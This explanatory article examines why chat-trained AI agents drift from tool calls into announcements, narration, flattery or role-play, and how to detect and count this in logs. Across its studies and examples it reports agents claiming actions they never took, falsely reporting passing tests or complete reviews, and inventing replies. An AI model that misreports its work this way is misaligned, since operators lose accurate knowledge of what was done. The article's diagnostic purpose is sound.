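# Why chat-trained AI agents talk or role-play instead of doing their task

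## How a chat model is made to act

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model's output can trigger actions, such as a search, a payment or an e-mail, and the results come back as new input. The model is usually one trained to hold conversations. Agents of this kind have a recurring fault in which the model stops producing actions partway through a job and produces only talk. It may announce a step it never takes, play out a scene in character, or trade compliments with another agent. Recognising or repairing this fault requires understanding how the model's text becomes actions.

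### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A large language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the network on a vast body of human writing to reduce its errors in predicting the next token. The result is called a base model. It can already converse roughly by continuing a script, if its prompt introduces the speakers and includes some sample dialogue, and a program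 alternates its text with the user's.

Chat tuning trains the model itself to converse, starting with example dialogues. For *InstructGPT*, the model family OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human labelers wrote examples of the output they wanted, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Some of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's service and some from the labelers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of training as standard practice. The examples have a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker starts and stops. If a program leaves out the token that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*.

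The next stage of training rewards the model for replies that people prefer. In *InstructGPT*, researchers collected labelers' judgements of model outputs and trained a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. They then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. Labelers found the resulting answers more appropriate, and the answers followed explicit constraints in the instructions more reliably. The labelers judged the outputs as text to be read, which is one reason to suspect chat tuning when an agent talks too much. Developers now commonly train chat models to use tools as well, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* notes.

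### A tool call is a piece of text

In that guide's example, a developer gives a model the description of a function that looks up temperatures, and a user asks how warm it is in Paris. The model generates a short structured record between two tags, with the function's name, the place and the unit. The function has not run yet because, as Hugging Face warns, "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." The surrounding program has to find the record, run the function, add the result (22) to the conversation and run the model again. The model then tells the user that it is 22°C.

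Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. It tells words from actions by reading labels in the model's output, which OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, its family of open models. Each message consists of a header, some content and a closing token. An answer for the user has the label "final" in its header and closes with a token that means "return". A tool call names a tool as its recipient and closes with a token that means "call". The harness stops sampling when the model produces either token. Words and actions therefore come out in the same stream, and only a few tokens distinguish them. A sentence such as "I am sending the order now" can be fluent and correct in every detail, but it has no effect unless the model also makes the tool call.

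The labels can also go wrong. In a post titled *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer reports that an agent handled short jobs well, but on questions that needed about five or more tool calls, it would eventually write a call as raw text. The harness treated this as the final answer and ended the run. This is one user's account and includes no diagnosis, but it does show that a formatting error can make a run end with text instead of a tool call, even when the model hasn't drifted into conversation.

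Announcing a step is also fine, as long as the model then makes the tool call. The gpt-oss format has a place for a "preamble", a message that tells the user which tools the model is about to call. Some prompts explicitly request such announcements. The default instructions described in *ReAct Agent*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, tell the model to describe its tool calls before making them.

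### The loop, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes much the same cycle:

1. The harness assembles the input: the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, then descriptions of the available tools, then the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles have ranks. In Codex the order of priority runs from system through developer and user down to assistant, the role of the model's own messages.
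2. The model generates a turn, which may contain text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. The harness runs the calls. It may pause first so that a person can approve them, as in OpenAI's *Running agents*.
4. The harness adds the results to the record and samples the model again on the whole of it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a turn without a tool call, or until the run hits a limit on turns or spending.

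Anthropic's own illustration is a request to fix failing software tests. In the first turn the model calls a command that runs the tests, and three fail. In the next it calls a tool that reads two files. Then it edits one of them and runs the tests again, which pass. The fourth turn contains only a sentence reporting the repair, and the run is over. (Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply. To find the point where an agent stopped acting, the narrower sense is the useful one.)

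The trajectory is the full record of messages, calls and results. The harness feeds this record back to the model at each step, so the text that the model continues includes its own earlier output. Because a model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, and Anthropic's toolkit summarises the older part. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts with every request.

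### When a turn contains only text

In a chat product, a reply without a tool call means it is the user's turn. Many harnesses apply this convention to agents. Codex shows the message to the user and waits, though Bolin points out that the message may be a question rather than an answer. Anthropic's toolkit ends the loop and returns the text as the result. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation for another toolkit, describes a model response without a request for further action as the normal, successful way to finish.

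None of these rules tests whether the model did the work. For this reason, GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the company's Copilot coding agent, distinguishes a signal that fires whenever the loop stops from one that requires the model to declare the task complete. A run may end without the second signal, so a developer who watches only for the first will count runs that ended with an unkept promise as finished.

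Some harnesses do respond to a text-only turn. According to UK AISI's documentation, models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then don't call it, so its standard agent finishes only when the model calls a "submit" tool. Until then, the harness answers any turn without a tool call with an automatic message asking the model to proceed or submit. If a developer switches the submit tool off, the run by default ends at the first text-only turn. Copilot's autopilot mode, meant for work without a person present, also sends a reminder, which tells the model to stop planning and start implementing. Its interactive mode sends none. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, used one fixed reply, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The same model could therefore appear to stop early in one harness and keep talking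 in another.

### Tone, job and character

System prompts often tell the model what to be as well as what to do, and people use the word "persona" for instructions that have little in common.

Some prompts set a tone. One of OpenAI's examples for gpt-oss puts "Use a friendly tone" next to the definitions of three functions, two of which look up the weather. The instruction affects how the model reports the weather but doesn't specify whether it should look the weather up. A sample prompt from Hugging Face asks the model to reply in the style of a pirate. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model correctly answers, in pirate dialect, that a human can't eat any.

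A job is a different sort of instruction because it comes with duties. The prompt for the sample agent in UK AISI's documentation first describes the model as a player of Capture the Flag, a type of hacking exercise, then specifies the machine, the commands and the exact format of the string that the player must find. "You are the shop's manager" works in the same way if the prompt also specifies what the manager must get done.

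Shanahan and colleagues argue that when the text so far describes a speaker, the most plausible continuation is whatever someone of that description would say, and that the character changes as the conversation adds to it. A model can therefore role-play without a user asking it to. Anthropic's researchers, in what they call the persona selection model, treat even the ordinary assistant as a character that the language model simulates, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. On this view, an agent whose system prompt contains no persona still has one, the helpful conversational assistant. Companies also shape that character on purpose. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 3 was its first model to receive "character training" as part of fine-tuning.

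A single line can set a tone, assign a job and describe a character, as in "You are Mags, the cheerful manager who has run this shop for thirty years." If the agent then chats with its suppliers and orders nothing, the builder cannot tell from the line alone which of the three caused this, or whether any of them did.

### One order, placed and described

Shopkeeping is a common test for agents. *AutoVend* (2026) lists successors to Vending-Bench that cover online stores and a supermarket. Shopkeeping is also a convenient example because an order either reaches the supplier or does not. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, the agent buys goods by e-mail and must give the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge.

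In an invented example that follows the same pattern, the system prompt makes the model the manager of a shop and tells it to reorder any drink that falls below twenty cans. The harness sends a reminder when the model replies with only text, and ends the run when the model calls a submit tool. The two runs below start from the same point.

| Turn | Order placed | Order only described |
|---|---|---|
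| 1 | Calls the stock tool. Result: 6 cans of cola left. | Same call, same result. |
| 2 | Calls the supplier search. Result: a wholesaler sells cases of 24 for $14 and delivers on Thursdays. | Same call, same result. |
| 3 | Calls the balance tool. Result: $310 in the account. | Same call, same result. |
| 4 | Calls the e-mail tool with an order for two cases, the shop's address and its account number. Result: message sent. | Text only: it is now e-mailing the wholesaler for two cases, with the address and account number. The harness sends its reminder. |
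| 5 | Calls the inbox tool. Result: the wholesaler confirms two cases for Thursday. | Text only: the order has gone out and the cola will arrive on Thursday. The harness sends its reminder. |
| 6 | Calls the submit tool and reports two cases of cola due on Thursday. | Calls the submit tool and reports two cases of cola due on Thursday. |

On Thursday one shop receives 48 cans and the other receives nothing. The final reports are identical, so an owner who reads only those won't know about the difference until the shelf is empty. The trajectory shows the difference at turn 4, where the second run contains a narrated action, one that the model describes as under way although no tool call carries it out. The text includes every detail the e-mail needed, but the harness didn't send it because it wasn't in a tool call. A harness that stops at the first text-only turn would have ended the run there,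 with only the model's promise as the result.

Turn 5 is worse than turn 4 because the model reports as done what it had only announced in turn 4. This is not very surprising if, as Shanahan and colleagues describe, a model continues a record in keeping with what the record already contains. The model had last written that the order was on its way, and the reminder did not contradict this. The submit tool did not help either. It guards against a run ending by accident, but the harness cannot itself check the report that comes with the call.

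The pattern does occur outside invented shops. Backlund and Petersson quote an excerpt from a run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model current in early 2025, in which the model repeatedly announces that it is using a tool to move on to the next day. It never calls the tool, and it receives the same reminder after each announcement.

The two runs in the table have the same system prompt, tools and first three results. The same model could produce both, because it samples each token from a probability distribution. The question is therefore when the text-only version of turn 4 becomes likely, and how much the model's training, its instructions, the conversation so far and the harness each contribute to that.

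## Recognising and counting talk that replaces action

To find out what makes a text-only turn likely, a developer must first distinguish it from the other text an agent produces, then count it the same way in every run. The evidence for both is in the log, which here means the tool calls and results that the harness records. The rest of the trajectory is the model's own account of its work.

### Six forms

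The table gives invented samples from the shop in the earlier example, where the agent has to order cola from a wholesaler.

| Form | Sample | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a step and stopping | "I have everything I need for the order. Next I'll write to the wholesaler." | The last turn contains a promise and no tool call. |
| Narrated action | "I've e-mailed the wholesaler. Two cases are on their way." | No successful e-mail call comes before the claim. |
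| Inventing the environment's reply | "The wholesaler has answered. They can deliver on Thursday." | The answer appears in the model's own text and in no tool result. |
| Endless thanks, praise or farewells | "Thank you again for this wonderful partnership. Until Thursday, my friend!" | Message after message adds no fact, request or decision. |
| Taking the other party's role | "We can offer you cola at $14 a case. How many would you like?" | The shop's agent makes an offer that only the wholesaler can make. |
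| Acting out a character | "Thirty years behind this counter, and the bell still lifts my heart. Let me tell you about my first summer here." | Feelings or memories fill the turns, and the calls that the task needs stop. |

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on scientific research tasks, reports a case of announcing and stopping. Qwen3.7-max had to form a hypothesis and test it with code. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it wrote that it was stopping after the first stage and was "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no code, and the run scored zero.

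OpenAI has had the same problem with its own models. OpenAI (2025) told developers not to ask GPT-5-Codex for preambles, because the model would then stop before finishing the task. The *Codex Prompting Guide*, which OpenAI wrote for a later model, extends the warning to upfront plans and status updates, and the guide to GPT-5.3-Codex repeats it. An announcement can therefore end the run with some models, even though it does no harm with gpt-oss, whose format has a place for preambles.

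Narrated action is harder to spot because the text describes a finished job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained only calls that read existing records and files.

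Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often talk replaces action in one kind of work. They gave 12 recent models five file-review jobs and checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, since one line found only in a given file was enough to count that file as read. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the jobs to strain an agent's thoroughness, and they warn against applying these rates to agent work in general.

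Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, provide a vocabulary for invented replies and similar errors. They define a hallucinated action as one that rests on fabricated or misread information, and distinguish three types:

- actions that conflict with the task's instructions, such as pursuing a goal that the user never set;
- actions that conflict with the history of the run, such as repeating a step that is already complete;
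- actions that conflict with what the environment shows, such as clicking a button that doesn't exist.

An action can also be wrong without being hallucinated, as when an agent opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software. In one of the benchmark's cases, an agent tries to switch a chat window from one colleague, Mike, to another, Mark. The switch fails and the window still shows Mike, but the agent carries on as if it had worked and sends Mike the message containing Mark's password. Zhang and colleagues also found agents that got no answer from a user, made one up and acted on it. They suspect that training on open-ended dialogue causes this, but they didn't test it.

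Some of these agents never stop calling tools. The message to Mike was a valid call, so a developer who looks only for missing calls would not notice anything wrong. To find an invented reply, the developer has to trace each fact the agent relies on back to a tool result or an instruction. It is unclear how common the problem is. Zhang and colleagues froze runs at moments they had selected as risky and asked each model for its next action. Most models hallucinated in about 30% to 45% of these cases, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figure is weak evidence about ordinary turns.

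Thanks and apologies are easy to overlook because each message is reasonable by itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,623 accounts of failures in delegated work from Reddit posts. One user complained that a coding agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The agent kept running without progress in 15.4% of the accounts, reported actions it had never taken in 10.3%, and handed the work back early in 4.5%. Only 1.3% were about excessive flattery or apology.

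These percentages reflect what people choose to post about. At the start of their study, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a failure, and none mentioned excessive flattery and apology. When the researchers later described this behaviour to 16 experienced users, 13 said they had encountered it. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore underestimate how common it is.

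*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts any reasoning or tool call after the final answer as a failure to stop. This mechanical check would detect two agents that keep saying goodbye after they reach a deal, but not agents that start praising each other halfway through the negotiation.

When an agent takes the other party's role, its sentences can all make sense even though the other party should be saying them. The paper on CAMEL, an early system in which two chat models cooperate, lists this among the system's failures, and a later study of agents in conversation called it echoing. A reader can check for it by asking which party was in a position to make each offer, promise or instruction.

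A model may also start role-playing without an explicit request. The forum post *Models not making it clear when they're roleplaying* describes a chat in which a user asked Gemini 3 to extend a theorem about matrices to a setting where the theorem makes no sense. The model twice explained the obstacle, but the user told it to come up with something anyway and invent whatever it needed. The model replied "Challenge accepted" and produced a nonsensical theorem, which it later used to prove both a famous conjecture and its opposite.

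The user recognised the change from the model's tone. A commenter replied that the model had already explained that the task was impossible, so it had good reason to take the request as an invitation to pretend. Either way, the model never said that it had stopped being serious.

That was a chat, where tone was almost the only evidence besides the mathematics. In an agent's trajectory, the tool calls are better evidence. An agent can run a shop in the voice of a pirate and still order everything on time. Role-play is a concern when the agent keeps up the voice but stops placing orders, or when, as part of the story, it states facts that no tool returned, as happened in Anthropic's Project Vend, where a model ran a real shop.

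### Talk that belongs in a run

An agent should ask a question when the answer matters to the outcome and neither the instructions nor a tool can provide it. If the shop's owner has set no spending limit and the wholesaler sells only by the pallet, the agent should ask before it buys. Among the failures in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, 1.2% were needless questions and 4.2% were consequential steps taken without asking. A developer who treats every question as stalling may end up with an agent that asks too little.

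A progress notice is useful if it is short, contains something new and doesn't interrupt the work. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of agents that help people find places and routes, instructs its simulated user to treat a reply of only "Planning..." or "Hold on" as a failure and end the conversation. The simulated user may also leave after two consecutive turns without new information. Developers can apply the same rules to logs, but they should read each notice together with the rest of its turn, because "Three orders sent, two to go" doesn't interrupt the work when the same turn contains the next tool call.

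A refusal also produces a turn without a call, but the model declines the task instead of pretending to do it. In the file-review tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's security safeguards led it to refuse the three jobs that involved examining code, so Smyth and colleagues judged its reporting only on the other two. Counting the refusals as stalled runs would have confused a safety policy with a reporting fault.

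When a trajectory includes an agent's private reasoning, long reasoning can look like talk. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, labelled passages from two agents that repair software. In HyperAgent's runs, 24.0% of the labelled passages were reasoning and 17.3% were execution, compared with 15.7% and 29.5% in SWE-Agent's. Since both agents do repair code, neither proportion is in itself a sign of failure. The test is whether the reasoning leads to a call. A turn with ten paragraphs of deliberation followed by an order is slow, but it still includes an action.

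When an agent fails because it lacks the ability, its log still shows attempts. In one *RobotWorld* (2026) benchmark task, a robot controlled by the model Kimi failed at pouring and acknowledged a tipped bottle and missed grasps in its notes. *RobotWorld* rightly does not treat this as a false claim of success. Better instructions about persistence would probably not have improved the robot's grip.

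Some turns without a tool call contain no text either. The small model in *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026) tended to end long runs with an empty message and no tool call. Its harness detected this and reminded the model to give a concrete answer, after which the model resumed. Such turns need their own category because the agent has stopped, but there is no sign that it is conversing or playing a character.

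### Five counts

Five counts cover most of what a developer needs, with each pass through the loop counted as one turn:

1. **Share of turns with a tool call.** Divide the turns that contain at least one call by all turns.
2. **Share of turns that change the environment.** Count only turns in which a call succeeded in altering something outside the conversation, such as an order, a file or a payment. Looking up the stock doesn't qualify.
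3. **Longest stretch without action.** Find the largest number of consecutive turns without a tool call.
4. **Share of claimed actions found in the log.** List the actions that the final report presents as done, and divide the number with a matching successful call by the length of the list.
5. **Task success.** Check the state of the environment at the end against the conditions of the task, without using the agent's report.

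The following invented run uses the same shop and harness as the earlier example. The agent must order five drinks: cola, lemonade, water, orange juice and iced tea.

| Turns | What the trajectory contains | Turns with a call | Turns with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Look-ups of stock, suppliers, prices and the bank balance | 6 | 0 |
| 7–9 | Order e-mails for cola, lemonade and water, all sent | 3 | 3 |
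| 10–13 | Checks of the inbox, the first with a one-line progress notice | 4 | 0 |
| 14 | Order e-mail for orange juice, rejected because of a wrong address | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | Text only: the juice order has gone out | 0 | 0 |
| 16–21 | Reads the wholesaler's thanks and sends thanks back, three times over | 6 | 3 |
| 22–34 | Text only: memories of the shop's early days, and a remark that the iced tea is ordered | 0 | 0 |
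| 35–36 | Two checks of the stock | 2 | 0 |
| 37–39 | Text only: three farewells | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Submit tool, with a report that all five drinks are on order | 1 | 0 |

The agent called a tool in 23 of 40 turns, or 57.5%, and changed the environment in 6, or 15%. Its longest stretch without a tool call was 13 turns, from turn 22 to turn 34. The agent reported five orders, but the log contains three, or 60%. The task failed because the agent never ordered two of the drinks.

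The 15% figure is too high because any e-mail counts as a change to the outside world, so the three thank-you messages count as much as the three orders. If the developer counts only changes that the task required, the figure falls to 3 of 40, or 7.5%. The last of these came in turn 9, and the agent did nothing that the task needed in the remaining 31 turns. When an agent works through e-mail or chat, pleasantries are also tool calls, and the first two counts cannot separate them from messages the task needs unless someone specifies in advance which changes matter.

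The orange juice example shows why the fourth count needs a successful call. A program that searched the log for an e-mail mentioning juice would find one and credit four claims out of five, even though that call returned an error message. Some tools return no clear result, and then the right entry is "unconfirmed", because missing feedback doesn't prove that the action failed. *RobotWorld* reports such a case in a stacking task, where the system recorded success although the robot's final command to release the object had received no confirmation.

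The choice of harness can also make a failed run look active. If this harness had stopped at the first text-only turn, the run would have ended at turn 15. The agent would have called a tool in 14 of 15 turns, or 93%, and its longest stretch without action would have been one turn. It would have behaved identically up to that point and still failed the task. In a real case, the research agent stopped after four turns, too few for its shares to be informative. These counts are therefore comparable only between runs in the same harness, and each should come with a note of how the run ended.

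Task success is also an imperfect measure, because an agent can sometimes pass a test by talking instead of acting. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks from public datasets after removing tools that the tasks required, and some agents still produced the correct output. In 91 of the 100 such cases that the researchers checked by hand, the model had answered directly without calling any required tool. It may have seen the answers in training.

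An agent can also reach its goal and fail to notice. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that move through simulated spaces, the model InternVL3.5-38B met the physical goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around. A score that requires both reaching the goal and reporting it would mark these runs as failures without showing that the work was complete.

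Runs without a final report need separate treatment in the fourth count. *CodeActionBench* (2026) asked robot-controlling agents to declare whether they had succeeded, and found false claims of success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts in three configurations. Some attempts, including four that had succeeded, ran out of time or tool calls before the agent could declare anything. Scoring those as false claims would blame the agent for a limit the harness imposed.

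### What agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied this sort of comparison to SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and most come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Each session could supply three records: a plan (the steps that the agent announced in its text or entered in a task list), a log of its tool calls, and a report (its final message). A language model split the plans and reports into single steps and claims, and a program sorted everything into six types of action, including reading, writing and executing. Fixed rules matched claims to calls by the file or command that each claim named. The same model then judged the claims that the rules couldn't match.

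Their main measure, omission, is the share of the log that the report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (calls that at least one claim refers to ÷ all calls)

In the shop run, the report refers to three of 23 calls if the rejected e-mail doesn't count, so omission is 1 − 3/23, or 0.87. Mean omission over the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

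Much of the omission comes from the difference in length between sessions and reports. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one call, so a four-claim report on a 59-call session could cover no more than 7% of the log, even if every claim were true. High omission is also a weak warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The result is better evidence about how little someone learns from the report alone than about the agent's honesty.

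The comparison with the plan bears more directly on narrated action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far an agent departed from its plan as

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose that an agent plans to read, write and execute, but the log contains read, read and execute. Two of the three planned steps occur in order, so divergence is one third. If the agent then reports that it read, wrote and executed, the report matches the whole plan but only two thirds of the log. The difference, also one third, is what the researchers call repair. It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

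The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), meaning that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. An agent that promised an order in one turn and, without placing it, reported it as done in the next would produce this pattern.

However, the evidence is indirect. The scores are coarse because they are based on only six types of action and about four claims per report, and fewer than half the sessions contained a plan the researchers could use. The researchers don't claim that the reports were false or that the models intended to mislead. None of their measures detects role-play, so an agent could tell stories for twenty turns, write an accurate report at the end and receive a normal score.

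### When a model grades the transcript

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is impractical, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their judge before relying on it. They hid its verdicts on 99 claims and decided by hand whether an action in the log supported each one.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
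| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge agreed with the hand coding on 55 of the 99 claims. Given how often each answered "supported", they would be expected to agree on 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The judge's errors were mostly accepting claims that the hand coders rejected. It accepted 66 claims in total, while they accepted 36.

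Such a judge is less useful for comparing prompts than its average error suggests. In this sample it accepted 81% of the supported claims (29 of 36) and 59% of the unsupported ones (37 of 63), a difference of only 22 points. If a new prompt raised the true share of supported claims by 10 points, the judge's figure would rise by about 2, and the improvement could be lost in the noise. The researchers left out the easy claims that the rules had settled and balanced the sample across the judge's verdicts, so the exact percentages apply only to this sample. They drew no conclusions from the judge's count of unsupported claims. They based their findings on the comparison with plans and on omission, which an overgenerous judge could only make look lower than it was.

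Other judges have done better on other questions. Gao and colleagues had a model label the kind of behaviour described in a sentence. It agreed with the main human coder at a kappa of 0.74 for broad categories and 0.71 for narrower ones, but the test covered only 20 sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 160 frozen moments, and the judges matched human labels about 76% of the time. In both studies, the judges had a bounded passage and a fixed set of labels. It is harder to decide whether anything in a log of dozens of calls supports "the bug is fixed", and a fluent claim may sway the judge as it sways a human reader.

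Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this problem by dividing the work between a program and a judge. The program used the tool records to list the files the agent had opened. The judge received this list and the agent's report, but not the trajectory, and decided only whether the report disclosed the gap. It therefore did not have to search for evidence.

The shop's developer could do the same. A program can count the calls, the changes and the longest stretch without action, and can list the successful orders. A model can handle the parts that need reading, such as deciding whether "the cola is sorted" means that an order was placed. The developer should still label a random sample by hand without seeing the model's answers, and should count the narrated actions the model missed separately from those it flagged wrongly. A model that is right 90% of the time can still miss every narrated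 action if they make up less than a tenth of the sample.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the developer removes the character from the system prompt, then runs 50 tasks with the old prompt and 50 different tasks with the new one. The success rate rises from 48% to 52%, which is a change from 24 tasks to 26.

For a success rate p measured on n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate groups, the two variances add up:

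√(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.52 × 0.48/50) ≈ 0.10

The gap is 4 points and its standard error is 10. An approximate 95% interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the developer cannot tell from this test whether the new prompt helps, harms or does nothing. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,250 tasks per prompt. Even then, a true difference of 4 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,450 tasks per prompt.

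Running the same 50 tasks with both prompts is more efficient, because the difficulty of each task then affects both success rates. Suppose 40 tasks turn out the same way under both prompts, 6 succeed only with the new one and 4 only with the old. The success rates could still be 52% and 48%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 6 points, so a 4-point gap is still well within chance.

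Large differences can be detected with fewer runs. In the file-review tests, Claude Opus 5 concealed or denied the gap in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews (59%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 75 of 78 (96%). The same formula gives a standard error of about 7 points for this 37-point difference, so chance variation between independent runs is very unlikely to explain it. But the runs repeated only five jobs, and Smyth and colleagues point out that repetition can't replace a wider range of tasks.

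The same caution applies to the turns within a run. Fifty runs of 40 turns do not provide 2,000 independent observations, because one text-only turn makes the next more likely when the model continues its own record. The shop's agent produced thirteen text-only turns in a row. The developer should calculate each count once per run, average the figures over repeated runs of the same task, and then compare them across runs.

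## What happened in long-running experiments

The best-known cases of agents that drift from work into talk come from experiments that lasted days or months. The builders usually set up one shop or one simulated town. Even an experiment with tens of thousands of turns can be a single run, so the details of the set-up matter more than they would in a benchmark. In several cases, the set-up explains the drift as much as the model does.

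### A shopkeeper and its CEO

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, the company of Backlund and Petersson, who made Vending-Bench. Willison quotes part of the system prompt in *Project Vend*. The prompt told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that it should earn a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices, talk to customers on Slack and e-mail suppliers. People checked the e-mails before they were sent.

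Claudius lost money, mostly through its own actions. It sold metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched the price, gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. It also claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls a "strange identity crisis". The job description may have contributed to this, because shop owners are nearly always people, and a model that continues a described character in the most plausible way could easily give the owner a body and clothes. This is only a guess about one episode, but similar confusion occurred in the AI Village, another long experiment from 2025, where agents without a shop sometimes planned to attend their own events in person.

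For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got customer-tracking software, a web browser and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets, such as selling a hundred items in a week. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel.

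Seymour Cash, the CEO, wrote strict messages but made much more lenient decisions. One message banned margins under 50%, reserved all financial decisions for the CEO and ended with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." The same message understated the gap to its $15,000 revenue target by $63.55. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and store credits both give up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's decisions.

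The persona had therefore changed the agent's writing much more than its decisions. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast episode, Backlund describes the usual exchange. The CEO first insisted on the margin, Claudius explained the customer's difficult situation, and the CEO made an exception.

On some mornings the staff found that the two agents, Seymour Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night. In the excerpt that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash declares "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". Claudius congratulates it and lists their achievements, including 27 notes on the journey and the business's growth from local to four continents, although the shop only ever had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Both agents kept announcing a final confirmation and then carried on chatting. This is a nearly pure case of endless praise, although each Slack message would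 have counted as a tool call.

Petersson suspects that the models fell back on their training as helpful assistants after hours of talking only to each other, when their input consisted mostly of their own messages. He says he doesn't know if this explanation is right. Anthropic notes that the agents' exchanges resemble the "spiritual bliss" conversations it had seen when testing Claude models. The set-up also made long conversations more likely, because it connected two copies of the same model, required one to report to the other, and let the channel run overnight.

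It is unclear whether the nightly talk harmed the shop. Anthropic doesn't say how many nights the agents spent this way or whether it affected any orders, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared during the same phase. Two agents with a business to run can spend a night exchanging praise, but the evidence doesn't show that this replaced work they would otherwise have done.

Firmer prompts eventually stopped the rambling. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and the employees who were Claudius's customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

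Backlund told Latent Space that with a more recent Sonnet model, the two agents divide the work quite well, with Seymour Cash on new projects and Claudius on daily requests. They still quarrel. In one incident Seymour Cash, the CEO, told Claudius to stay away from a purchase, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and finished it before reading the message. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. The exchange was as theatrical as the earlier ones, but it concerned an order Claudius had actually placed.

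### Agents that were stuck

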